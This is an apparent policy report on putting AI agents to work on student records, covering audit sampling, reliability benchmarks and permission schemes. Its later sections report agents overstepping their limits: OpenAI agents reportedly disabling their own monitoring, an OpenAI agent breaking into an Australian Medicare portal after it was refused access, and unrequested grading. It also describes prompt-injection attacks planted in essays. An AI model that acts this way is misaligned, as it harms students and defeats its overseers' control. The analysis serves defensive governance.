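Programming provides better data on supervision without step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around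 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each action and start watching for moments when they need to step in. It therefore argues against rules requiring approval of every action. The company sells the agent, and its data do not settle the matter because they measure interruptions but not the mistakes that users missed. People who keep using a product for hundreds of sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

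People often interrupt an agent to steer it rather than to prevent harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that they mostly stepped in to correct misunderstood tasks and less often to stop risky actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

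Only part of this applies to student records. A programmer watches her own project as the agent works, can run tests on the result and can usually restore an earlier version. An auditor in a registrar's office would see a sample of the agent's actions days later, and correcting a student's record then would not give her back a place she had lost. Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of actions as apparently irreversible, but nearly half of the actions in that sample involved software. Its example of an irreversible action was emailing a customer, and a student office sends emails all day.

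Knowledge of the work itself may carry over better. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that users with at least intermediate knowledge of their task reached a verified success in 28 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with 15 percent for novices. Whether they worked in software made little difference. A registrar who knows the transfer rules might therefore direct an agent well without being able to program. But the study defined success as users getting what they set out to get, and a registrar can get what she asked for and still harm a student.

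### How many cases to check

Suppose a college's agent records 10,000 transfer credits a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen credits, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Credits checked | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39 percent |
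| 100 | 63 percent |
| 200 | 87 percent |
| 299 | 95 percent |
| 459 | 99 percent |

The college needs to check 299 credits, about 3 percent of the total, for a 95 percent chance of finding a problem. This assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she misses half of them, she needs to check 598. The audit also works only where there is a right answer. If two experts would disagree about a credit, the auditor may record a difference of opinion as an error.

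A sample of 299 would contain about three of the year's 100 errors, so the audit leaves nearly all of them in place. It is meant to reveal that something is wrong. Staff then have to find the cause and search the other records for the same fault.

The timing of the checks matters as much as their number. At about 200 credits a week, an auditor who checks 20 a week needs 15 weeks to reach 299, and by then the agent has made around 30 mistakes. The college would do better to check every credit for the first week and a half, then check a smaller share. It should return to full checking whenever it changes the model, the rules or a connected system.

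A random sample can also miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose 200 of the credits come from one college with an unusual grading scale, and the agent gets 20 of those wrong. A general sample of 299 has only about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of these errors. A separate sample of 29 credits from that college has a better than 95 percent chance. Auditors should draw separate samples for groups whose records are likely to differ from those the agent usually handles, including students from abroad and from the armed forces.

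### Escalation, reversal and notice

Some cases should go to a person before the agent acts. Virginia Tech calls in a second human reader when the AI model and the first reader differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. An agent recording transfer credit could likewise stop for human review when two methods of matching a course disagree, when a document is missing, or when the result would delay a student's graduation. A case may also need a person even when no one doubts the agent's accuracy. Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) found in *AdvisorX* that academic advisers preferred to answer in person when a student was distressed or facing failure, regardless of the quality of the software's reply.

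Escalation will miss some cases. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports tests in which a customer-service agent handed over more than 90 percent of the cases that needed a person (recall), and more than 90 percent of the cases it handed over did need one (precision). Even at 90 percent recall, one in ten cases that need a person would stay with the agent. The audit therefore has to include cases that the agent classified as routine.

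The student can check her own case if she knows that something has changed. A useful notice would give the old and new entries, the rule the agent applied, and a way to have a person reverse the action by a stated date. That date should fall before the next deadline that depends on the record, and the college should count the time from when it sends the notice. The college also needs enough staff to respond in time. A two-week right of reversal would have been of little use at Highline when replies were taking nearly three weeks.

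Notices work best when the mistake hurts the recipient. A student who gets credit for a course she never took has little reason to complain, and may discover the problem only when she struggles in the next course. Auditors should therefore look especially hard for errors in students' favour.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo in time

Critics object that some harm can't be undone by the time anyone finds it. If an agent wrongly rejects an applicant in March, the applicant may have accepted another university's offer before an audit in May, and finding the error then helps only later applicants.

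Advocates can reply that delay also does permanent harm. An applicant who hears nothing until May might have gone elsewhere too, and no audit will count her case as an error. This is a good reason to compare the agent with the office as it actually runs, including its backlog. But it does not show which of the two harms more students, and none of the colleges using these systems has published the figures needed to find out.

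A more practical reply is to separate the agent's decision from its effect. The agent could drop a course at a student's request while the registrar holds her place for two days. It could make offers but send every proposed refusal to a person, and the university could honour offers made in error. These measures bring the position closer to delegation by stakes and reversibility, though an action that nobody had thought to list would still go ahead without approval. A holding period also protects only against harm that someone can still prevent, so it wouldn't help a student whose disability assessment the agent had emailed to the wrong person.

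## Are agents accurate enough to act on student records?

Sorting tasks by stakes and auditing a sample afterwards both depend on agents making few mistakes. By late 2026, agents could complete far longer and harder tasks than most of the work in a registrar's office, but they were not necessarily reliable on short, routine ones. Even an agent that reasons perfectly will get a student's case wrong if her record lacks information the decision depends on.

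### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The model itself may finish much sooner.

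In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a programmer, who can run tests on its work and throw away the failures. It would be little use for recording transfer credit, because staff would have to redo every credit to find the wrong ones. Models do much better on tasks far shorter than their horizon, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon wouldn't necessarily get half of a registrar's five-minute jobs wrong. But the registrar needs to know the error rate on those jobs, which the horizon doesn't measure.

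The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's method assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, roughly as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

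Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 put b at about 0.58. On that curve, the model would reach 95 percent success only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less, and a registrar would want better than 95 percent.

That extrapolation is unsafe because the curve fits short tasks badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed with length. Most changes to a student's record take a clerk a few minutes, so they fall in the range where a task's length predicts least about whether an agent will get it right.

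The long horizons are also imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that they could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time was more stable, changing by less than 10 percent however the analysis handled uncertainty in the human timings.

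### Work without a checkable answer

Models are weaker at matters of judgement, such as whether a student's illness justifies a late withdrawal, than at questions that are easy to check, such as whether she has 120 credits. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November tests included some tasks that required judgement. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

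Figures from real work are also lower than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They completed 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice, where work is messier than in a test. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that appears finished can still contain mistakes that are hard for people to correct.

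AI research is much harder than most student administration, so a registrar shouldn't expect these success rates. The differences between tasks are more relevant. The same agents at the same company succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A university that has tested its agent on enrolments has therefore learned little about how the agent would handle transfer credit.

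### Right once and right every time

Someone using a chat model can often ask again if an answer looks odd, but an agent that processes a thousand requests overnight usually gets one attempt at each. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much these two situations differ. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer easily, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

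The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, and they gave at least one right answer in every question family within four attempts. When Kelly and colleagues required the models to be right across repeated runs and variants, the average for the same five fell to 85.8 percent.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary questions, because each family of questions started from one that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrong at least once in four tries. The models also take it without tools, so it isn't a test of agents. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the questions over the previous six months.

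Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text. Counting mugs is different from reading a scanned transcript, but a college whose agent reads scans should test it on scans. Cheaper models were also much less consistent, and one scored only 18.6 percent. This matters because schools don't always get the best model. Instructure's documentation for its Canvas agent named a model from October 2024, so the scores of the leading models in November 2026 may be a poor guide to how well a teacher's agent performs.

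### τ-bench

An agent working on student records has to talk to someone, look things up, follow a written policy and change a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this combination in customer service. Its retail part has 500 invented customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and its airline part has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The agent gets a policy document and about a dozen tools, roughly half of which can change the data. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

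In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent must process only the bottle's return and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent only if the database matches the single correct version and the agent's messages include both figures.

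This scoring is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss policy violations. For example, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before returning an item. An agent that skips this step still passes if the database ends up in the right state. Similarly, an agent that dropped the right course without asking the student to confirm would pass a university version of the test.

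Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which suits work where someone can test every attempt and keep the good one. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

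pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. The benchmark then averages the result over all tasks. For an invented agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, the two measures quickly move apart:

| Tries (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 2 | 98 percent | 62 percent |
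| 4 | 100 percent | 33 percent |
| 8 | 100 percent | 2 percent |

A company can make the same agent look excellent or useless by choosing which column to report. For changes to student records, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts, because enrolling one student correctly doesn't help another whose enrolment is wrong.

In 2024 the best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed about 61 percent of retail tasks and 35 percent of airline tasks on one try. When it tried each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on only about 25 percent of them. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but the pattern in its results is still useful. If every retail task had been equally hard, with a 61 percent chance of success on each try, GPT-4o would have succeeded all eight times on only 2 percent of them. The actual figure was much higher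 because it could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. It had most trouble with complicated lookups, special rules and requests with more than one part. An office that finds a similar pattern can give its agent the kinds of request it handles reliably and have staff handle the rest.

### A similar test for a registrar's office

Later versions of τ-bench come closer to what happens in a student office. In τ²-bench, as described in *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer can also operate the system, as a student might use the enrolment portal while an agent advises her. Another extension, τ-trait, varies the customer's personality and behaviour to test whether agents serve different people equally well. It has 218 tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and remote healthcare, according to *CAST* (2026). *T1-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can remember earlier results in a conversation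 while they search, book, change and cancel across several services.

τ-bench, τ²-bench and τ-trait do not cover education, but a university could adapt their design. It would need a copy of its student information system filled with invented students, its real written policies, and a set of requests that each have one correct outcome. In one task, a student might ask to drop chemistry when this would take her below full-time enrolment, and the policy might require an adviser's approval. The correct outcome would be an unchanged record and a message to the adviser. Other tasks should include students who write in a second language or change their minds halfway through. Unlike τ-bench, the test should also check the log for whether the agent asked for confirmation.

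Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to find instructions that allowed more than one outcome. A registrar who wrote and tested tasks in the same way would probably discover that some of the university's own rules are ambiguous. To be 95 percent sure that an agent's error rate is below 1 percent, a college needs to see it handle 299 varied cases without a mistake. Twenty successful sales demonstrations would be compatible with an error rate of more than 10 percent.

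### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that is 98 percent accurate at each step completes ten steps without an error about 82 percent of the time, and twenty steps about 67 percent of the time. The formula is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy at each step and n is the number of steps. It assumes that every step matters, that errors occur independently, and that nothing catches them.

Checks and retries can change the result a great deal. Suppose that software catches a share d of the wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and lets the agent try each rejected step once more. If the second attempt is as good as the first, the chance of ending up with a correct step rises from p to

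p + (1 − p) × d × p

| Steps | No checks | Checks catch half of errors | Checks catch all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 percent | 90 percent | 99.6 percent |
| 20 | 67 percent | 81 percent | 99 percent |
| 50 | 36 percent | 60 percent | 98 percent |

So a long task can still succeed even if no step is perfect. Agents already benefit from checks like these, because a registration system will reject a course number that doesn't exist or an enrolment in a full class. But it will accept a valid request to drop the wrong course. Retrying also helps only if the agent is likely to do better the next time. An agent that has misread "C or better" as "a pass" may misread it again, and if it has already sent an email, retrying won't undo that.

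Errors often cluster instead of occurring independently. Suppose an agent gets every step wrong for the 2 percent of students whose transcripts use an unusual format, and every step right for everyone else. Its accuracy per step is still 98 percent, but 98 percent of ten-step jobs succeed, compared with 82 percent if errors were independent. The college sees a higher overall success rate, even though the same students get a wrong result every time.

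The formula is too pessimistic when some steps don't matter. An agent that opens the wrong catalogue page may notice and search again. For these reasons, a college should measure how often whole jobs end correctly instead of multiplying the accuracy of single steps.

### What looking things up can correct

Grounding an answer in documents or records fixes errors caused by missing knowledge, as long as those sources are the right ones. Lewis and colleagues' system got most answers wrong when it used a copy of Wikipedia from the wrong year.

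Grounding helps much less with errors in using the information. The agents in τ-bench were given the whole policy and could look up every order, but GPT-4o still failed about four in ten retail tasks. The questions in Humanity's First Exam need no specialist knowledge, so a search engine would rarely have helped with the ones the models got wrong.

A citation makes these errors easier to find if someone follows it. Suppose the catalogue requires a C or better in CHEM 102 within the last five years, and a student earned her C six years ago. An agent might tell her that she qualifies and link to the current page for the right course, even though that page contradicts the answer. A college can estimate how often this happens by having someone compare a sample of answers with the passages they cite. Counting how many answers have citations would not detect such errors, because these answers have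 them too.

An agent that always retrieves the latest course catalogue can get a student's degree requirements wrong while citing an official source. Universities often hold students to the requirements from the year they enrolled, so a student who started in 2024 may need the 2024 catalogue.

It is safer to have ordinary software apply exact rules. In τ-bench, the agent has to work out from the policy how many bags an airline passenger must pay for, but the tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Similarly, a university can have its degree-audit program compare dates and grades and return "requirement not met", so the agent only has to write the explanation.

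### Whether agents are deterministic

McConahay (2026), a senior consultant at AACRAO, the American registrars' association, is more reassuring about agents in student information systems. In an article on that year's conference of Ellucian, which sells such systems, he writes that these agents, unlike chatbots, use a deterministic model. He defines this as a system that follows reliable, preset rules, so the same input always produces the same output. If he were right, a registrar could test a request once and count on the same result every time.

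Much of the software around the language model behaves consistently. Yao and colleagues wrote the tools in τ-bench as ordinary programs, so the same request to the same database always has the same effect. The model's behavior varies. Their agents succeeded on some attempts and failed on others with the same task, rules and starting data, which is why they needed pass^k, a measure of how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. Some of the variation between attempts came from the simulated customer's wording, but real students vary their wording too.

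Developers can reduce the variation by setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero, but this doesn't always eliminate it. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that models running on companies' servers gave different answers from run to run even at that setting. In two experiments with made-up words, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for only 32 and 36 percent of items. Made-up words give a model little information to work from, so its answers about a prerequisite should vary much less.

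The other half of McConahay's definition, about rules set in advance, fits agents even less well, because they choose their own steps. McConahay also expects them to interpret what a user intends. A supplier may well sell a fixed sequence of steps as an "agent", and McConahay's description could be accurate for that product. A registrar can check whether a product works this way by sending the same request to a test copy 20 times, then rewording it and sending it again.

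### Incomplete and outdated records

McConahay's strongest warning, which applies even if agents are predictable, is that an automated process without a complete, current record can produce decisions that are "technically executed but factually wrong". Universities spread a student's information over several systems, including the official record, the degree-audit program, admissions software and data warehouses. An agent that comes with one of these systems may have access only to the data in that system.

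Suppose a student passes general chemistry (CHEM 102) at a community college over the summer. Her transcript arrives in August, but nobody has entered it on her record by the night before term. That night, an agent checks everyone enrolled in organic chemistry, finds no CHEM 102 on her record and drops her. It has identified the right student, read her record accurately and applied the correct rule. A reviewer who looked only at the record and the rule would agree with the decision.

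A better model would not prevent errors caused by incomplete records. If 2 percent of the students an agent checks have a relevant credit missing from their records, the agent will wrongly drop all of them even if it reasons perfectly. τ-bench cannot detect these errors because its designers treat the database as correct. A university could detect them by including students with deliberately outdated records in its own test.

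McConahay wants institutions and suppliers to agree on shared data standards so that agents can work across systems, and AACRAO is developing some. Such standards would help when the missing transcript is in another database, but not when an adviser promised a waiver in conversation. Zheng and Hoolsema also put data quality first, arguing that agents won't perform well without it.

A clerk would see the same incomplete record, but she might know that transcripts are always behind in August, or the student might tell her about the summer course. An agent can get some of this information by asking. In the admissions process that Zheng and Hoolsema sketch, an agent that finds a gap in an application contacts the applicant or the school, then passes the completed file to a member of staff. A registrar could apply this to enrolment by letting the agent act on a recorded grade but not on a missing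 one alone. The agent could enrol a student whose record shows a B in CHEM 102, but if the record showed no grade, it would have to check for unprocessed transcripts and ask the student before dropping her.

Wrong entries can also spread. McConahay warns of procedural drift, in which small errors compound over time. If an agent records that another college's statistics course counts as calculus, it may later treat that entry as a precedent and give the next ten students the same credit. The matching entries then make the mistake look correct. Staff can trace these errors back only if each entry shows its source, its date, and whether a person or an agent made it.

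## Can an agent be kept within the authority it was given?

An agent can find the right record, apply the right rule and still do something nobody permitted. Suppose a history teacher asks her agent to extend Maya's essay deadline to Friday because Maya has been ill. The agent changes the deadline correctly, then finds that Maya's previous essay has no mark and enters one. Even if the mark is fair, the teacher only authorized the agent to change the deadline.

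An agent may exceed its authority because it has more access than its task needs, because it mistakes an instruction for permission to do something else, or because it follows instructions written by someone other than its principal. Software can remove unneeded access, but it cannot make a model interpret its principal's instructions correctly or ignore other people's. Narrow permissions limit the damage when the model makes either mistake.

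### More access than the task needs

An agent that uses the teacher's login to move Maya's deadline also gets all the teacher's other permissions. In *AI Agents: Guidelines and Concerns*, the University of Missouri System tells staff not to open Canvas with an agentic browser the university has not approved. It also warns that students' agents could collect restricted information such as the class roster.

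The same guidance repeats a report that Perplexity's Comet browser logged in to Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. The evidence for this is thin. The guidance says only that Comet "is said to have" done it, and names no teacher, college, date or source. It credits its other examples to named people, including Anna Mills, whose own account of testing Comet covers quizzes but does not mention grading.

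Without the user's original request, nobody can tell whether Comet acted unprompted or literally followed a broad instruction, such as "deal with whatever is outstanding in my course". The report also leaves open whether any marks reached students.

An agent using an instructor's login could plausibly grade work without being asked, because the login includes the right to grade. According to the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agents, Comet shows its actions in a sidebar but gives the user little opportunity to take over or correct it while it works. A college could reasonably guard against unrequested grading without assuming that it is common. If the agent's credentials did not allow it to enter marks, it could not do so, however it understood its instructions.

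### Instructions mistaken for permission

Narrow access helps less when the agent needs the permission it misuses. A teacher might ask her agent to tidy up a course, meaning it should put the pages in order, and the agent might delete last year's quizzes and the students' answers. She has the right to delete them and the agent needs some power to reorganise the course, so Canvas would receive a valid request. A new teaching assistant could also misunderstand her, but would probably ask before deleting anything.

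In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A school should therefore keep an agent's logs, permissions and approval settings under an account the agent cannot use, so that it cannot switch off its log even if it treats an instruction as permission to do so.

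An agent may also treat a refusal as an obstacle to its task instead of a limit on its authority. The clearest public example comes from a government website.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It lacked the safeguards usual in public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs events from emails and messages that the government released. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

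The break-in happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why some reports give the earlier date.

The direct harm was small. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated health care statistics, not individual medical histories or bank details. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but disclosed in its notification that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The agent was doing research, which should need only read access.

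Official accounts of the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare differ. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other websites, including the Institute's, appeared to be "entirely normal". The later timeline describes an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data from the Institute. In both accounts the agent obtained only public information from the Institute, but the attempt described in the timeline is hard to call normal.

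Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, and emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. The agency found the email almost 36 hours later. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". His government accepted 18 recommendations from a review and plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

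This case may not apply directly to schools, because an assistant inside Canvas has fewer tools than OpenAI's internal agent had, and public models come with more safeguards. But the portal was an old system, and many universities have old systems too. The minister responsible has since asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform. If a dean asked a capable agent for last year's pass rates, the agent might run into a login page on one of the university's old systems.

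The program around the model can reduce this risk by letting the agent contact only websites on an approved list and by ending the job when a site refuses access. The dean would then receive a message that the pass rates are restricted, and could ask the person responsible for them. Both limits work even if the model would otherwise keep trying, as long as the agent has no other route to the internet.

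### Text written by someone else

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in a document or web page as an instruction. Suppose a teacher's agent reads 30 essays to find those that cite no sources, and one contains a sentence telling marking software to report a full bibliography. If the agent obeys, the student has given an order to the teacher's agent. This can also happen without anyone intending harm. If a worksheet tells pupils to email their answers to a partner, an agent summarising it might send an email.

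*AI on autopilot*, from the University of Toronto's security office, warns that a browser agent may carry out instructions hidden in a page without the user's knowledge. The agent may also lack the suspicion that leads a person to close a badly made fake login page.

Better models have reduced the problem of prompt injection but have not removed it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent it, because a language model has no firm internal boundary between instructions and other text. It advised designing systems so that a model that follows injected instructions can do little harm. OpenAI wrote the same month that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that about 1 percent of attacks on its browser agent succeeded when it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.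 The company said this rate was still a meaningful risk.

A registrar should not treat that 1 percent as an ordinary error rate, because attacks are irregular. An agent misreads transcripts at a fairly steady rate, so a sample taken in May helps estimate the rate in June. But nobody may attack a college's agent for a year, and then someone may try hundreds of times in one night. The attacker also chooses the target, which could be a grade or the address of a student in hiding.

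Ibrahim and Li (2026), two researchers at Huawei, draw a similar conclusion in *Overlaying Governance*. They argue that instructions to the model cannot reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. They propose that the system around the model should instead give the agent only the authority its task requires and check each request against fixed rules.

### A separate identity for the agent

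When an agent uses a teacher's login to change a deadline, Canvas records that the teacher changed it. If the change is wrong, the log doesn't show whether she or the agent made the mistake. Ibrahim and Li propose giving each agent its own identity and letting it act only under a user's delegation. The log could then record that the history assistant changed the date on the teacher's behalf, and under which permission.

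A separate identity also makes it practical to give the agent less access than its user has. If the agent does something it shouldn't, the IT office can suspend it without locking the teacher out of her course. She also never has to hand over her password, which matters because agentic tools may capture personal or institutional information and store data from automated sessions, as McMaster University warns.

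*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying every agent's identity to an accountable person for a limited time. The identity would also cover the model itself, so that other systems can detect if the model is swapped. Much of the design is for open networks where no central office can vouch for anyone. A university already has an office that issues accounts, so it could start with something simpler. But it would still need to consider swapped models, because a supplier might replace the model in August and keep the name of the agent that the registrar tested in May.

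Separate identities do little, however, about the browser agents that students run under their own logins.

### Six types of delegation for one teacher's agent

Once an agent has its own identity, someone has to decide what it may do in the teacher's name. Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation. The examples in the table apply them to the history teacher's agent.

| Type | Meaning | The history teacher's agent |
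|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever the user may do | It can read her messages, enter marks and delete the course |
| Scoped | The agent may take only some actions or reach only some data | It can change due dates in History 201 |
| Conditional | The permission holds only in certain circumstances | It can act only if the model answers are still hidden |
| Temporal | The permission starts or ends at a set time | Its access ends on Friday at five |
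| Depth-bounded | The agent may pass authority on only a set number of times | It can ask a calendar agent for help, but that agent cannot ask another |
| Group | Several people must authorise the delegation | It can correct a released grade only after the teacher and the registrar agree |

These types can be combined. The teacher could let the agent move due dates in History 201 by no more than a week, until Friday at five, and forbid it to pass the permission on. Full delegation is the exception, because any added condition or limit would make it narrower. An agent gets full delegation when a teacher logs in and hands over her browser.

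Permissions that expire protect a teacher who forgets to revoke them. Otherwise, an agent she set up for one week in October would still have access in May. But a permission can also expire halfway through a job, leaving 15 students with the new deadline and 15 with the old one. Before starting, the program should check that it has enough time to finish. If it has to stop early, it should tell her which changes it made.

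Limiting how many times agents may pass on authority does not protect much by itself, because a single transfer could still give a second agent all the authority the first one had. Ibrahim and Li therefore require the scope of authority to narrow along the chain of delegation, as Tomašev and colleagues also propose.

Group approval suits changes that one person should not be able to make alone. A school might require any two of three named people to agree before an agent may correct released grades. The software can count the approvals and check that they come from different people, but it cannot measure how carefully each person reviewed the correction.

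### How the software checks a request

Ibrahim and Li turn these ideas into a rule that software can apply each time an agent asks for something. For permission to view an item x, the rule is:

V(x) = H(x) ∪ (S(x) ∩ D(x))

V is everyone who may view the item, and H is the people the institution's existing rules allow to view it. S is the agents currently working in the item's part of the system. D is the agents whose authority traces back, through one or more delegations, to someone in H. The symbol ∩ means an agent must be in both S and D, and ∪ adds those agents to the people in H.

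In their worked example, a user authorizes an agent to read a folder of design documents for one hour. Similarly, the history teacher would delegate to the agent for an hour, and the system would open a session for it inside History 201. When the agent asks to open the folder of assignments, the software checks that the teacher may open the folder, that her delegation is still valid and that the folder belongs to History 201. All three are true, so it allows the request. If the agent asks for a folder from her geography course, the request fails the test for S. After an hour, any request fails the test for D, and the agent loses access even if it hasn't finished its work.

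Because D starts from the people in H, an agent cannot gain access that its user lacks. If the teacher hands History 201 to a colleague, she leaves H, so her agent leaves D without anyone having to cancel a separate permission. The university's existing rules for people stay the same, which should make the scheme easier to add to an old system.

An action can satisfy the rule without serving the teacher's purpose in delegating. An agent with permission to change due dates in History 201 could extend Mayank's deadline instead of Maya's, and the rule would allow it. Ibrahim and Li mainly restrict which data an agent can reach, because agents can take too many actions for anyone to list. Schools would often need finer limits. An assignment in Canvas includes its instructions and points as well as its due date, so permission to edit the assignment would cover all three. Giving the agent a tool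 that can change only the due date would be safer.

Ibrahim and Li support their scheme with mathematical proofs and with speed tests on artificial permission data. These can show that the software applies the rules correctly and quickly, but not that a busy IT office would write sensible rules. The design also requires every request to pass through the checking program, and an agent that works in the teacher's browser with her login doesn't pass through it.

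### Keeping private data, outside text and the power to send apart

The most serious leaks can happen only when an agent can read private data, encounters text from an outsider, and can send information out. The programmer Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If any one of the three is missing, outside text cannot make the agent pass private data to someone else.

A teacher's agent can easily acquire all three abilities: reading essays and emails that other people wrote, opening the gradebook, and messaging students. It can often do a particular job without one of them. An agent that answers questions about the gradebook doesn't need to read essays, and one that reads essays could leave its comments on a page that only the teacher can open instead of sending messages.

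When a job needs all three abilities, the school can divide it between two agents. Suppose the teacher wants to message students whose essays lack a bibliography. One agent reads the essays but has no access to records or messages, and it can return only "yes" or "no" for whether each essay has a bibliography. Ordinary software passes that answer to a second agent, which can see the class list and draft messages but never sees the essays. Text planted in an essay therefore cannot reach the agent that has access to student information.

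The separation depends on keeping the answer that short, because a free-form summary from the first agent could include the planted sentence. The arrangement protects privacy but not accuracy, since a student might still trick the first agent into answering "yes". It also makes the second agent less useful to the teacher, because it can't mention what was good about an essay it hasn't read.

The power to send also includes posting to a class discussion, sharing a document and typing a student's name into a web search. A message about Maya's illness may be worse for her if it goes to the rest of History 201 than if it goes to a stranger.

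How much a leak exposes depends on how much the agent can read, and a single platform can hold a great deal. The Canvas breach of April and May 2026, for example, appeared to involve students' private messages, though reports attribute it to an intruder and not to an AI agent. An agent with an administrator's permissions might be able to read many of the same messages, although it needs none of them for a job such as checking course pages for broken links. A university could give an agent doing that job access only to course pages, one faculty at a time.

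### Limits in the software and limits in the model

Policies for agents often put enforceable limits and hopes in the same list. The table separates them for the history teacher's agent.

| Limit | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Work only in History 201 | Software, through the agent's permissions |
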